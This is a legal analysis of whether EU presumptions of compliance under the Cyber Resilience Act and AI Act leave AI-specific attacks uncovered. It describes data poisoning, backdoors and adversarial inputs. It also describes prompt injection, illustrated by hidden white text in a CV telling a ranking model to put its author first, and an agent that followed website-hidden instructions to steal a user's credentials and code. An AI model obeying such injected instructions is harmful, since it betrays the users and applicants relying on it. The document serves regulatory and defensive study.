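# Does presumed compliance through general security standards leave AI-specific attacks uncovered?

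## What a presumption of compliance is, and what an attack on an AI model is

A presumption of compliance is a legal rule under which a product that meets one set of requirements, usually a technical standard, counts as meeting another. Legislators like such rules because statutes state broad goals, and firms want to know in advance how to comply. European Union product law has relied on these rules for decades, and some American states now offer firms a similar arrangement for cybersecurity.

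These standards are mostly general security standards, written for any product or organisation rather than for AI. A product that contains an AI model has weaknesses that other software lacks, because an attacker can manipulate what the model learns or how it interprets its input. The open questions are whether presumptions based on general standards leave such attacks uncovered, and whether firms check less once the law treats them as compliant.

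Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications with a language model. The software meets a general security standard. Recruiters log in with two factors, and the company encrypts stored applications and ships security patches within days. One applicant adds a line of white text on a white background to her CV, telling the model to rank her first, and it does. She did not break into any system, and every control in the standard was working. Whether the company has met its legal duty to make the product secure depends on which kind of legal rule it relies on and what that rule covers.

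### Four legal devices

People use "presumption" and "safe harbour" loosely for several devices that take different things off a firm's hands.

EU product law sets binding essential requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn them into detailed specifications, called harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by its own means that the product meets the requirements. The European Commission's Blue Guide to the product rules (2024) gives a deeper risk assessment or a gap analysis as examples of the extra work.

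Article 27 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 regulation on the security of products with digital elements, limits the presumption of compliance to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". This limit doesn't fully address the worry about AI-specific attacks, because a requirement can be as broad as protecting the integrity of data. A standard might nominally cover that requirement but contain nothing about data that someone tampered with before a model was trained on it.

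Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products already on sale in each EU country, can rebut a presumption of conformity. Under the CRA, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a product presents a significant cybersecurity risk must evaluate it against all the requirements, and can order a repair, withdrawal or recall. If the maker does too little and the authority steps in to restrict the product, it must tell the Commission whether the fault lies in the product or in the standard. If another country objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified, and if the standard was at fault, it starts the formal procedure for challenging it. A separate article lets an authority act even against a fully compliant product if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers, for example, people's health.

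The Commission can also withhold the presumption from a weak part of a standard at the outset. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation gives an example in its guidance on a European security standard for radio equipment that handles financial assets. The assessment criteria in one clause did not properly address authentication risks, so a product that the clause applies to gets no presumption, whatever its design, and a third party must assess it.

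*Deemed compliance* goes further than a presumption, because a firm that fulfils the stated conditions of one law has by definition met a duty in another. The EU AI Act now uses both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, in which a system with certain cybersecurity certificates is "presumed" to comply, while one that meets the CRA's conditions is "deemed" to comply. An authority can still dispute whether the firm fulfilled those conditions. If the firm did, then on the usual reading of "deemed", the authority cannot rebut compliance with that duty, even with evidence that the product falls short of it in fact.

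A *safe harbour* removes or reduces a firm's liability after something has gone wrong if the firm met stated conditions, even if it was careless in some other respect. The person suing, or the regulator, can argue in court that the firm never met the conditions, and the firm usually has to prove that it did, though there may be little to dispute if the conditions are loose.

In American law, *preemption* means that federal law displaces state law, including the law under which injured people sue manufacturers. It removes the claim itself, so a plaintiff with strong evidence that a product was dangerous can still lose before a jury hears it. She can argue that Congress did not mean to displace her kind of claim, but that dispute is about the statute, so better evidence about the product often won't help her. Congress can narrow preemption by passing another law.

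For AI products, the most important difference between these legal devices is how much new evidence can affect the outcome. Researchers keep finding new ways to attack models, often after a product has gone on sale. An authority can use such a finding to overturn a presumption of conformity. The finding is much less useful against a deeming rule whose conditions the firm has met, and it may not help a plaintiff at all if federal law has displaced the claim.

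Even with the presumption of conformity, a European manufacturer must look for gaps in the standard. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, cites a note in the Blue Guide that a manufacturer using a harmonised standard must still carry out the risk assessment and check whether the standard covers all the risks of its product. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a notice from a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, adds that publication in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. Firms may still skip the check, since the omission will often go unnoticed until an attack succeeds.

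### What general security standards protect, and how firms obtain certificates

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that the system keeps working. Access controls and patching (repairing software flaws as they are discovered) help protect all three.

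The CRA's requirements, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, follow this pattern closely. A product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must control access, protect stored and transmitted data, for example by encrypting it, guard data and programs against unauthorised changes, and withstand attempts to overload it. It must also record relevant internal activity. The manufacturer must list the product's software components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute the updates, normally free of charge.

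A manufacturer can show that it meets these requirements in several ways. The lightest is internal control. The manufacturer compiles technical documentation, including its risk assessment and test reports, puts the CE mark on the product and signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility. No outsider reviews the product or its documentation beforehand. In an EU-type examination, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task) studies the documentation, examines specimens of critical parts and runs or commissions tests. It then issues a certificate or gives reasons for refusing one. A manufacturer can also have a notified body assess its whole quality system, or obtain a certificate under a European cybersecurity scheme where a suitable one exists.

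Under the CRA, makers of most products may assess compliance themselves, a procedure called internal control. Password managers, browsers, operating systems and routers belong to a class of "important" products, whose makers may use internal control only if they have fully applied a harmonised standard or one of its recognised substitutes. Firewalls always need outside assessment. High-risk AI systems generally follow the AI Act's assessment procedures, with exceptions for some important and critical products.

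There are also general standards for organisations. The best known is ISO/IEC 27001, under which an outside auditor checks how a firm manages information security. The resulting certificate describes the firm's management, so it can be accurate even if a model the firm sells is easy to mislead.

If the standard omits an attack, the assessment may miss it whether or not an outside body examines the product. The manufacturer of a password manager can avoid an outside examination by following the standard, so quite possibly nobody outside the firm will look for the omitted attack. When a notified body examines a product, its tests also follow the standard. It tests whether the manufacturer correctly applied the standard's solutions or, if the manufacturer chose its own, whether those meet the legal requirements. The notified body must also judge whether the design as a whole is adequate, so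 a conscientious examiner could raise an attack that the standard omits, but only if the examiner knows about it.

### Attacks that work through the model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently publishes. It distinguishes predictive AI, which sorts or scores its input, from generative AI, which produces text or other content. It also classifies attacks by whether they happen while a model is learning or after a firm has put it to use.

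In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples from which the model learns. The aim may be to ruin its performance in general or to make it fail on a few chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to react to a particular pattern, then adds that pattern to an input when he wants to cause an error. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for instance by tampering with a ready-made model that other firms build on.

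The term's boundaries are not settled. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard from May 2026 on the cybersecurity of AI systems, also applies it to the poisoning of data that a system retrieves while it operates. This wider meaning is more useful here because many products built on language models look up documents before they answer, so a rule that covered only training data would miss a good part of the problem.

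An *adversarial input* is an input made to cause an error in a finished model. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack evasion, and describe the input as similar to an ordinary one but altered so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Often a person would not notice the change. The well-known cases they mention include glasses that led a recognition system to misidentify the people wearing them.

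*Prompt injection* affects systems that can take their input as instructions, above all language models. CEN-CENELEC defines a direct and an indirect form. In a direct injection, the attacker himself gives the system crafted input with instructions meant to divert it from its intended use. In an indirect injection, he hides the instructions in something the system will process later, such as a document or web page. The applicant with the white text used an indirect injection, because the recruiter was the user and the CV carried the instruction. The damage can take many forms, and the index of attacks in the NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

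Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models partly by what the attacker needs to control, which gives a rough guide to how much ordinary security controls help. If the attacker needs to change the source code or swap the model file, access controls hinder him as they would with any other software. If he needs to alter the training data, access controls help when the data sits on the firm's own servers, but hardly at all when the firm collected it from web pages that anyone can edit. To use an adversarial input, he may only need to send the system something to process. Some attacks require no inside knowledge and use the same interface as every customer.

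Encryption has a similar limit, because information about training data may leak without anyone breaking the encryption. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even when a firm has kept its training data confidential throughout the learning stage, people who query the finished model may be able to extract information about that data.

Patching works least well against these attacks. A patch can permanently fix an ordinary software flaw, but a defence against prompt injection generally only makes the attack less likely to succeed, and someone has to measure by how much. Much of modern cryptography has formal proofs of security under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine learning methods in wide use, according to the NIST taxonomy, and many defences are used only because they seem to work, so a new technique may defeat them.

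This makes it unclear whether a language model's susceptibility to injected instructions counts as a "known exploitable vulnerability" under one of the CRA's requirements. If it does, hardly any product with such a model could lawfully be sold, and if it doesn't, that requirement offers no protection against the attack. The manufacturer's risk assessment, which determines how the requirements apply to a given product, is probably the way to resolve this. A recital to the CRA also mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks as risks to take into account for high-risk AI. The wording of the law is therefore broad enough to cover attacks on models, but it is harder to establish whether the standards and tests underneath it cover them too.

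People who write about AI security treat it as separate from conventional cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues leave traditional attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. The CEN-CENELEC draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, which firms are expected to handle under other standards. Both divisions make sense only if a firm does both kinds of work, and a presumption of compliance that accepts the conventional kind as sufficient gives firms less reason to do both.

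### How a presumption changes the case for testing

A firm can test its model against an attack even when no standard mentions that attack. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on what the firm stands to lose. A presumption of compliance can change whether it is worthwhile, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of causing €5 million of liability, so the firm's expected liability is €500,000. For €120,000, the firm can test the model and repair the flaws it finds, which cuts the chance to 4% and the expected liability to €200,000. That €300,000 reduction is more than the testing and repairs cost, so a firm that cares only about money will do them.

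A rule could then remove 80% of the liability. One version would apply to every firm that meets a general security standard that does not cover this attack. The other would apply only to firms that have tested for the attack.

| Rule | Expected liability without testing | Expected liability with testing | Saving from testing | Net of the €120,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | €500,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 | +€180,000 |
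| 80% relief for meeting a general standard | €100,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 | −€60,000 |
| 80% relief only for firms that test | €500,000 | €40,000 | €460,000 | +€340,000 |

If the 80% relief depends only on meeting the general standard, the firm stops testing, because the test costs twice what it saves the firm. The expected harm stays at €500,000, of which the firm now bears €100,000 and the victims €400,000. If the relief depends on testing, it gives the firm a stronger reason to test than it would have with no relief.

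Whether the firm tests also depends on the size of the relief. Under the general standard, testing saves €300,000 multiplied by the share of liability that remains, and the test costs more than it saves once the relief exceeds 60%. If the rule removed a third of the liability, this firm would still test, though a firm with a more expensive test or a smaller risk might not.

Real firms have other reasons to test. A successful attack drives away customers, and insurers and large buyers ask about security themselves. The 80% figure is also too high for some of the devices. A European presumption of conformity mainly affects orders and fines (under the CRA, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher), and a court may still find a product defective and award damages. Preemption, by contrast, can remove an entire claim. The example shows the direction of the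 effect, but measuring its size would take evidence from actual firms.

If relief is conditional on testing, firms will look for the cheapest test that qualifies. Suppose a token test costs €20,000 and cuts the chance of the attack only from 10% to 9%. If it earns the full 80% relief, the firm's expected liability falls to €90,000, and after paying for the test it is €390,000 better off than if it had done nothing. The thorough test leaves it only €340,000 better off, so the firm buys the token test, and nine-tenths of the original risk remains. Whether a presumption weakens or strengthens diligence therefore depends on its conditions, including how demanding the test has to be and who checks that the firm carried it out.

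## The EU AI Act: when a cybersecurity declaration counts as compliance

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies most of its requirements to high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, or if its maker intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applications, for example, is high-risk, so its maker must meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. Article 42 offers two shortcuts for showing compliance with those requirements: a European cybersecurity certificate or, since the summer of 2026, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). These shortcuts can create a gap in protection against attacks on the model only if Article 15 requires such protection.

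### What Article 15 covers

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires it to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

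Paragraph 5 also requires measures, "where appropriate", against AI-specific attacks. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

Prompt injection is missing from this list. The nearest entry covers inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, and whether an injected instruction fits depends on what counts as a mistake. A recruiter whose software puts a weak applicant first would certainly call that a mistake. An engineer might reply that the model followed the instructions in its input, and that the entry's bracketed terms, "adversarial examples or model evasion", have a narrower established meaning in research. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a practical guide that turns the Act into questions for firms, covers both adversarial examples and "white-fonting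 attacks", the trick with white text, in a single question about risks from input data.

"Model flaws" could also cover prompt injection, but the phrase has no settled counterpart in machine learning research, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. In ordinary software a flaw is usually a coding error, whereas the attacks listed before "model flaws" exploit models that work exactly as their developers built them. Nolte et al. propose reading the phrase as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. That would include a language model's failure to separate the recruiter's instructions from text inside a CV.

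The safest basis is probably the general duty at the start of paragraph 5. Nolte and colleagues treat the list as non-exhaustive and suggest testing unlisted vulnerabilities by replacing the AI model with a program that follows rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it was AI-specific. A program that counts keywords would ignore the hidden sentence "rank this applicant first", so that attack is AI-specific. Hidden keywords, a much older trick, would fool the program too, so they are not AI-specific. Whether white text counts as an AI-specific attack therefore depends on what the applicant wrote in it.

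The general duty in Article 15 protects against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase is most sensibly read to include the applicant, because the company invited her to send a CV but did not authorise her to change the ranking. It fits less well when the attacker is the system's own user, as in a direct injection, since a customer who types the instruction himself is hardly a third party. Article 15 therefore very likely covers indirect prompt injection but may cover only some direct injections.

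Even if Article 15 covers an attack in principle, a manufacturer that checks only for the attacks listed there can overlook it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the article broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation but find its list a poor match for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The list concerns tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, while an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it take a series of actions. In one of their cases, Google's Antigravity agent followed instructions that attackers had hidden in a website, stole a user's credentials and code, and sent them out.

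A successful attack doesn't by itself prove a breach of Article 15, because security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues read this as an admission that complex models can't resist every attack, and that some acceptable risk may therefore remain. The Act doesn't specify how many injected instructions a system must resist, so any claim to have reached "the level required under Article 15" is hard to check.

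### The certificate

According to paragraph 2 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, a system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The presumption applies "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers those requirements, and the Official Journal must have published the scheme's reference.

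At least one scheme, EUCC, appears to qualify formally. The Commission adopted it in January 2024 as the first scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, and it has applied since February 2025. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating products such as chips and smart cards. An evaluator tests the product against a document that lists the threats the product should withstand. A manufacturer could include poisoned training data or injected instructions among those threats, but EUCC is a general scheme and doesn't require this.

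If a certificate omits AI-specific attacks, it gives no presumption of compliance for them. An authority can check this by comparing the certificate with the list in Article 15, without attacking the model. Certification may prove of little use to makers of AI systems, but a gap in its coverage is unlikely to go unnoticed.

### The CRA declaration and its third condition

Article 42(3), the new paragraph, does not include the words "in so far as". If a high-risk system falls within the scope of the CRA and fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that regulation, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), an online edition of the CRA, lists those conditions in points (a) to (c).

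Point (a) requires the product to fulfil the CRA's general security requirements, such as access control and protection of data. Point (b) requires the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities to comply as well. These two points alone would leave a gap, because a CV ranker could meet a conventional reading of both and still follow instructions hidden in a CV. But point (c) also requires the EU declaration of conformity to demonstrate that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection required by Article 15.

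A declaration of conformity is a short document that names the product, the relevant laws, the standards applied and any notified body involved. The evidence stays in the technical documentation, which authorities can request. Lawyers can therefore read point (c)'s requirement to "demonstrate" compliance in the declaration strictly, as requiring actual evidence, or loosely, as requiring only a signed statement of compliance.

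On the strict reading, the manufacturer must have reached the level of protection that Article 15 requires, including against attacks on the model, and the declaration must rest on evidence of that protection. If an authority finds the model easy to hijack, it can argue that the manufacturer never fulfilled point (c) and that the system therefore never counted as compliant. This reading leaves no gap, but it is nearly circular, because a manufacturer must achieve what Article 15 requires to be treated as complying with it. The manufacturer avoids some paperwork and perhaps a second assessment, but still has to do all the work of protecting the model.

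On the signature reading, a declaration that asserts the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires is enough to demonstrate it, because the manufacturer accepts legal responsibility by signing. Declarations ordinarily work this way in EU product law. AI-specific attacks can then be left uncovered if a manufacturer applies a general security standard in full, honestly believes that this satisfies Article 15, and signs.

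The strict reading has better support in the text. Every product under the CRA needs a declaration anyway, so if a bare assertion were enough, point (c) would add almost nothing to points (a) and (b). The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, also support the strict reading, although their wording varies.

| Text | Limit on the deemed compliance |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 42(3) | The conditions in CRA Article 12(1) must be fulfilled |
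| CRA, Article 12(1)(c) | The declaration must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 |
| AI Act, recital 77 | Only "in so far as" the declaration, or parts of it, demonstrates that the system achieves the requirements |
| CRA, recital 51 | Only "in so far as" the declaration, or parts of it, covers the requirements |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, recital 19 | The same limit as in CRA recital 51; the interplay of the two laws stays as it was |

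The 2024 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* anticipated the rule before the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) was final. Under both that recital and CRA recital 51, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A manufacturer that omitted such attacks from its assessment would therefore struggle to argue that its declaration covers them.

According to recital 19 of the amending regulation, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new paragraph is meant to make the existing link between the two laws more visible. The recital also attributes the words "in so far as" to Article 12 of the CRA, but they appear in the CRA's recital 51, and Article 12 has point (c) instead. The drafters seem to have regarded the phrase and point (c) as the same limit.

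The recitals and point (c) set slightly different tests. Suppose a declaration covers encryption, access control and data poisoning but omits prompt injection. Under the recitals, the system is presumed compliant for everything the declaration covers, and the manufacturer has to prove the rest directly under Article 15. Under the strict reading of point (c), a declaration that fails to demonstrate the full level of protection gives no presumption of compliance. Either way, compliance isn't presumed for prompt injection. "Covered" is also an easier test to meet than "demonstrated", since a declaration can arguably cover a requirement just by naming it.

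Two points support the signature reading: recitals help courts interpret a law but don't bind them, and the legislature left "in so far as" out of Article 42(3) while keeping it in the paragraph directly above. A manufacturer's lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate, and that an amendment presented as simplification should reduce manufacturers' duties. Recital 19 largely answers both of the lawyer's arguments, because a change meant only to improve visibility need not reduce anyone's duties. A court would probably side with the strict reading, although few of these declarations will ever come before one.

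Even a careful, detailed compliance guide, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), omits condition (c) when it explains that a high-risk product which satisfies the CRA's essential requirements is deemed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The guide does limit the effect to "the covered requirements", and elsewhere it tells providers to carry out AI-specific security work as a separate step. But a product manager who read only its account of Article 12 could easily conclude that the general requirements were enough.

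### Attacks and accidents

The rule in Article 12 does not change the requirements on accuracy and robustness, so a manufacturer must meet them in full whatever its CRA declaration covers. This seems to be a useful backstop against adversarial inputs, since researchers call a model's resistance to them "adversarial robustness".

Nolte and colleagues think the Act uses the word "robustness" differently. They read robustness in paragraph 4 as concerning unintentional causes, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine producing images in an unfamiliar format, and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 as concerning deliberate acts. Cybersecurity would then cover resistance to adversarial inputs, even though this is usually called adversarial robustness, and resistance to jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. If they are right, the exception preserves the duty to guard against accidents,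 but a CRA declaration can count as compliance with the duty to guard against any deliberate attack on the model.

The drafting history supports them. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI placed resilience to attacks under robustness and accuracy, and the first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still counts resilience against attempts to alter a system's use as part of technical robustness, but they consider this a leftover from earlier documents. Gardhouse and colleagues also use the word in the older sense. In discussing misuse under Article 15, they define robustness as the ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert the safeguards.

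An authority that wanted to act against a manufacturer with a CRA declaration would have a reason to prefer this older meaning. It could treat a hijacked ranking as a failure of robustness, which no CRA declaration covers. The manufacturer would then have to meet the standard of "as resilient as possible", rather than the "resilient" required for cybersecurity. The separate list of attacks in paragraph 5 makes this hard to argue. The argument is easier where the same weakness also causes accidental failures. If a CV confuses the model by innocently quoting a job advertisement ("select the candidate who..."), the fault is plainly one of robustness, and fixing it might well make deliberate injections harder too.

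### Who checks, for which products, and from when

A manufacturer goes through one assessment for both laws, normally under the AI Act's procedure. Nannini and colleagues expect the vast majority of Annex III systems to go through internal control, a form of self-assessment. Among these systems, only biometric ones can require an outside body. The firm that signs the declaration therefore usually also decides the doubtful part of the rule, which is whether the declaration demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

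The CRA makes an exception for products it classes as important or critical. If such a product would need outside assessment under the CRA but only internal control under the AI Act, the CRA procedure applies to its cybersecurity. A notified body can then examine the product's security while the manufacturer itself assesses accuracy, human oversight and the AI Act's other requirements. According to CRA recital 51, the exception is meant to prevent the AI Act's lighter procedure from lowering the level of assurance for these products.

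For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, Nannini and colleagues expected outside assessment in every case. Under Recital 20 of the 2026 regulation, it is not always required. If product law lets the manufacturer choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system. A notified body under the AI Act may also check compliance with the CRA requirements, but only after the designating authority has assessed whether the body meets the CRA's conditions for notified bodies.

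Makers of many high-risk systems can't rely on Article 42(3), because the CRA doesn't apply to those systems. It excludes medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own security rules, as well as products made only for defence or national security. The maker of an AI diagnostic device, for example, has to show compliance with Article 15 by another route. For cars and aircraft, the AI Act's requirements mostly take effect through sector legislation, so the question of presumed compliance under Article 42(3) hardly arises.

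The CRA also covers remote processing only when it is part of a product. Software that customers use entirely through a website generally falls outside it, and much recruitment software is sold that way. One company could therefore rely on a CRA declaration while another with the same model would have to prove its compliance with Article 15 point by point.

The new paragraph applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation. The duty it eases, Article 15, takes effect with the other high-risk obligations on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The law firm Hannes Snellman lists 11 December 2027 for CRA Article 12, so an Annex III system will have to comply with Article 15 nine days before the CRA provision applies. No authority has yet had a chance to enforce Article 15 against a manufacturer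 with a CRA declaration, and the choice between the two readings is still open to argument.

Manufacturers could still get official guidance before then. A document on IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments exchange documents, lists planned guidelines on how the AI Act and the CRA interact, but timing may be a problem. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects member states' views on the amendment, Denmark objected to postponing guidance on the high-risk requirements and wanted it at least six months before the rules apply. For Annex III systems, that would mean early June 2027.

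### The CV ranker on the CRA route

Suppose two companies sell nearly identical programs for ranking job applications, which customers install on their own servers. Both are high-risk because they screen applicants, and both are products under the CRA, but neither falls into its important or critical classes. Each company therefore assesses its own program under the AI Act's internal control procedure.

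The careful company follows the advice in the recitals and includes manipulated CVs in its risk assessment. It changes the software so that the model receives only text a human reader could see. It then plants various kinds of instructions in 500 test CVs and finds that 12 of them, or 2.4%, still change the ranking. It records the result, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and signs a declaration that refers to Article 15 and the test report.

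The hasty company applies a general security standard in full. Its risk assessment competently covers stolen passwords, unencrypted files and late patches. It copies the sentence about Article 15 from a template and signs the declaration. A customer comparing the two declarations might notice only that one mentions an extra report.

Then an applicant who put white text in a CV reaches the top of both companies' rankings, and a market surveillance authority requests the technical documentation. The authority and the careful company can argue about whether 2.4% is appropriate for software that affects people's careers, and whether 500 CVs were enough. Article 15 seems to call for this kind of dispute about evidence. The hasty company has no evidence to discuss. On the strict reading, it never fulfilled point (c), so it must prove compliance with Article 15 directly, and it can't. On the signature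 reading, it has met Article 15's cybersecurity requirements even though the white text worked.

The authority would still have other grounds. It could argue under the CRA itself that a risk assessment was inadequate if it included no attack on the model. It could also use Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, which Article 42(3) doesn't affect. Article 9 requires manufacturers to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Gardhouse and colleagues see this as partly making up for the shortcomings of Article 15. Article 9 covers only risks that a manufacturer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers information. Hidden text in CVs is foreseeable and at least partly preventable, so the hasty company would have a weak defence. Article 9 helps less with new attacks, which are harder to foresee.

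### Whether the rule is worth having

The first argument for the rule is that it avoids duplicate work. Much of the work of securing an AI system is the same under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), because an attacker who can log in as an administrator has no need to fool the model. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is a case study of a tool that collects and analyses security alerts with the help of AI. The documentation for the tool's pilot covers 30 risks and 65 controls, measured against 27 objectives drawn from the CRA. For the component that lets the AI take corrective action by itself, the team added ten AI-specific controls to its ordinary ones for managing changes and administrator access. If such a product also counted as high-risk, a separate AI Act assessment would recheck most of the ordinary controls and find nothing new.

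The case study also suggests that a CRA file can include AI risks when a team looks for them. The evidence for the AI component is decision logs, records of human approval, a test of the kill switch and a plan for undoing the AI's actions. These would limit the damage after an attacker had manipulated the model, but none of them shows how easy the model is to manipulate, which a manufacturer relying on Article 42(3) would need to know.

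A single assessment may also be better than two. A team that considers passwords, software updates and model behaviour together can notice when a weakness in one makes another worse, such as when a hijacked model has permission to delete files. Separate teams could miss this. The benefit depends on the assessment including the model, which the signature reading makes optional.

Critics can object that the two shortcuts appear to give stronger protection to the manufacturer with weaker evidence. A manufacturer that pays an outside evaluator for a certificate gets a presumption of compliance, which an authority can rebut and which covers only what the certificate covers. A manufacturer that assesses itself and signs a CRA declaration is deemed compliant, which is on its face the stronger protection. Strict enforcement of point (c) would remove most of this mismatch, because deemed compliance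 would then protect a manufacturer only as far as the evidence behind its declaration supports.

The standards could make the problem worse. A harmonised standard under the AI Act would define what manufacturers should test, but little is available yet. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which reports a trial assessment of a facial emotion recognition system, names the lack of published harmonised standards as one of two gaps between that assessment and compliance with the Act. Nannini and colleagues warn that the general standards being prepared under the CRA don't address data poisoning, prompt injection or adversarial inputs, and that a different committee is writing the AI-specific standard, prEN 18282. A manufacturer that follows only the CRA standards will therefore produce thorough documentation that doesn't cover the model.

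The planned guidelines could remove much of the doubt with little extra work. The Commission could state that a declaration demonstrates the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15 only if it names the attacks on the model that the manufacturer considered and identifies the test reports. A company that has tested its model would only have to add a few lines to a document it already signs, while one that hasn't would have to run the tests or sign a statement that an authority could disprove by asking for the reports.

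## The general and the AI-specific European security standards compared

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, have split the security of AI products between two committees. The committee on cybersecurity and data protection writes general standards for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), and the committee on artificial intelligence writes standards for the AI Act. The third organisation, ETSI, has published a security standard for AI and is drafting CRA standards for particular products, such as browsers and routers. The numbers of adopted European standards begin with EN, and those of drafts begin with prEN.

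### Which standards carry legal weight

As of early December 2026, none of the standards below gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the CRA or the AI Act.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Reference in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-2 | Managing security risks over a product's life | Published 18 November 2026 | None, and none planned |
| prEN 40000-1-3 | Handling vulnerabilities | Draft | Expected |
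| prEN 40000-1-4 | Catalogue of security controls | Early draft, due October 2027 | None expected at present |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's security management | Published | None under the CRA |
| prEN 18282 | Attacks specific to AI, for high-risk systems | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 | Possible after adoption |
| EN 304 223 | Baseline security for any AI system | Published December 2025 | None |

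EN 40000-1-2 matters most of the general standards. According to the European Commission's November 2026 news item *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out principles for a wide range of products, and more than 30 CRA standards are in preparation. But *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article from the same month by the product-compliance firm IBF Solutions, reports that there are no plans to list EN 40000-1-2 in the Official Journal. Of the general CRA standards, only prEN 40000-1-3 is likely to be listed there.

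The rules confuse even people who keep up with them closely. In the comments on *Summary of European Commission implementing decision of a standardisation request*, an online document about the CRA standards, one contributor had marked only the product-specific standards as giving a presumption of conformity. Another then concluded from the Blue Guide that general standards can also give one.

For most AI products, the presumption of conformity may be very narrow. Software that ranks job applications, for example, belongs to none of the CRA's important or critical classes, so no product-specific standard applies to it. If the Official Journal lists only the general standard on vulnerabilities, the maker is presumed to comply only in how it finds and fixes flaws. The maker must still show by its own means that the product itself is secure, so the presumption gives it little excuse for leaving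 the model unprotected.

EN 40000-1-2 will still influence what manufacturers check, because they need a way to show compliance and a published European standard is the obvious choice. IBF Solutions advises them to treat such standards as key documents even when the Official Journal doesn't list them. Under Article 12 of the CRA, deemed compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements also depends on whether the product meets the CRA's own requirements, and a manufacturer can use an unlisted standard as evidence that it does.

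Important products, such as firewalls, will have their own standards. ETSI published 17 final drafts in August 2026, and CENELEC is preparing others for industrial products. These product-specific standards could leave out AI features for a different reason. In IBF Solutions' firewall example, the product-specific standard would apply to the core function of monitoring traffic and blocking unauthorised communication. Makers would assess extras such as analytics and dashboards against IEC 62443-4-2, a generic standard for industrial components that is unlikely to get a reference. A language model that summarises security alerts would presumably count as an extra.

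### What the general texts require

Annex I of the CRA begins with a broad requirement that products have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to their risks. It then lists thirteen specific requirements, including secure default settings and the permanent deletion of data.

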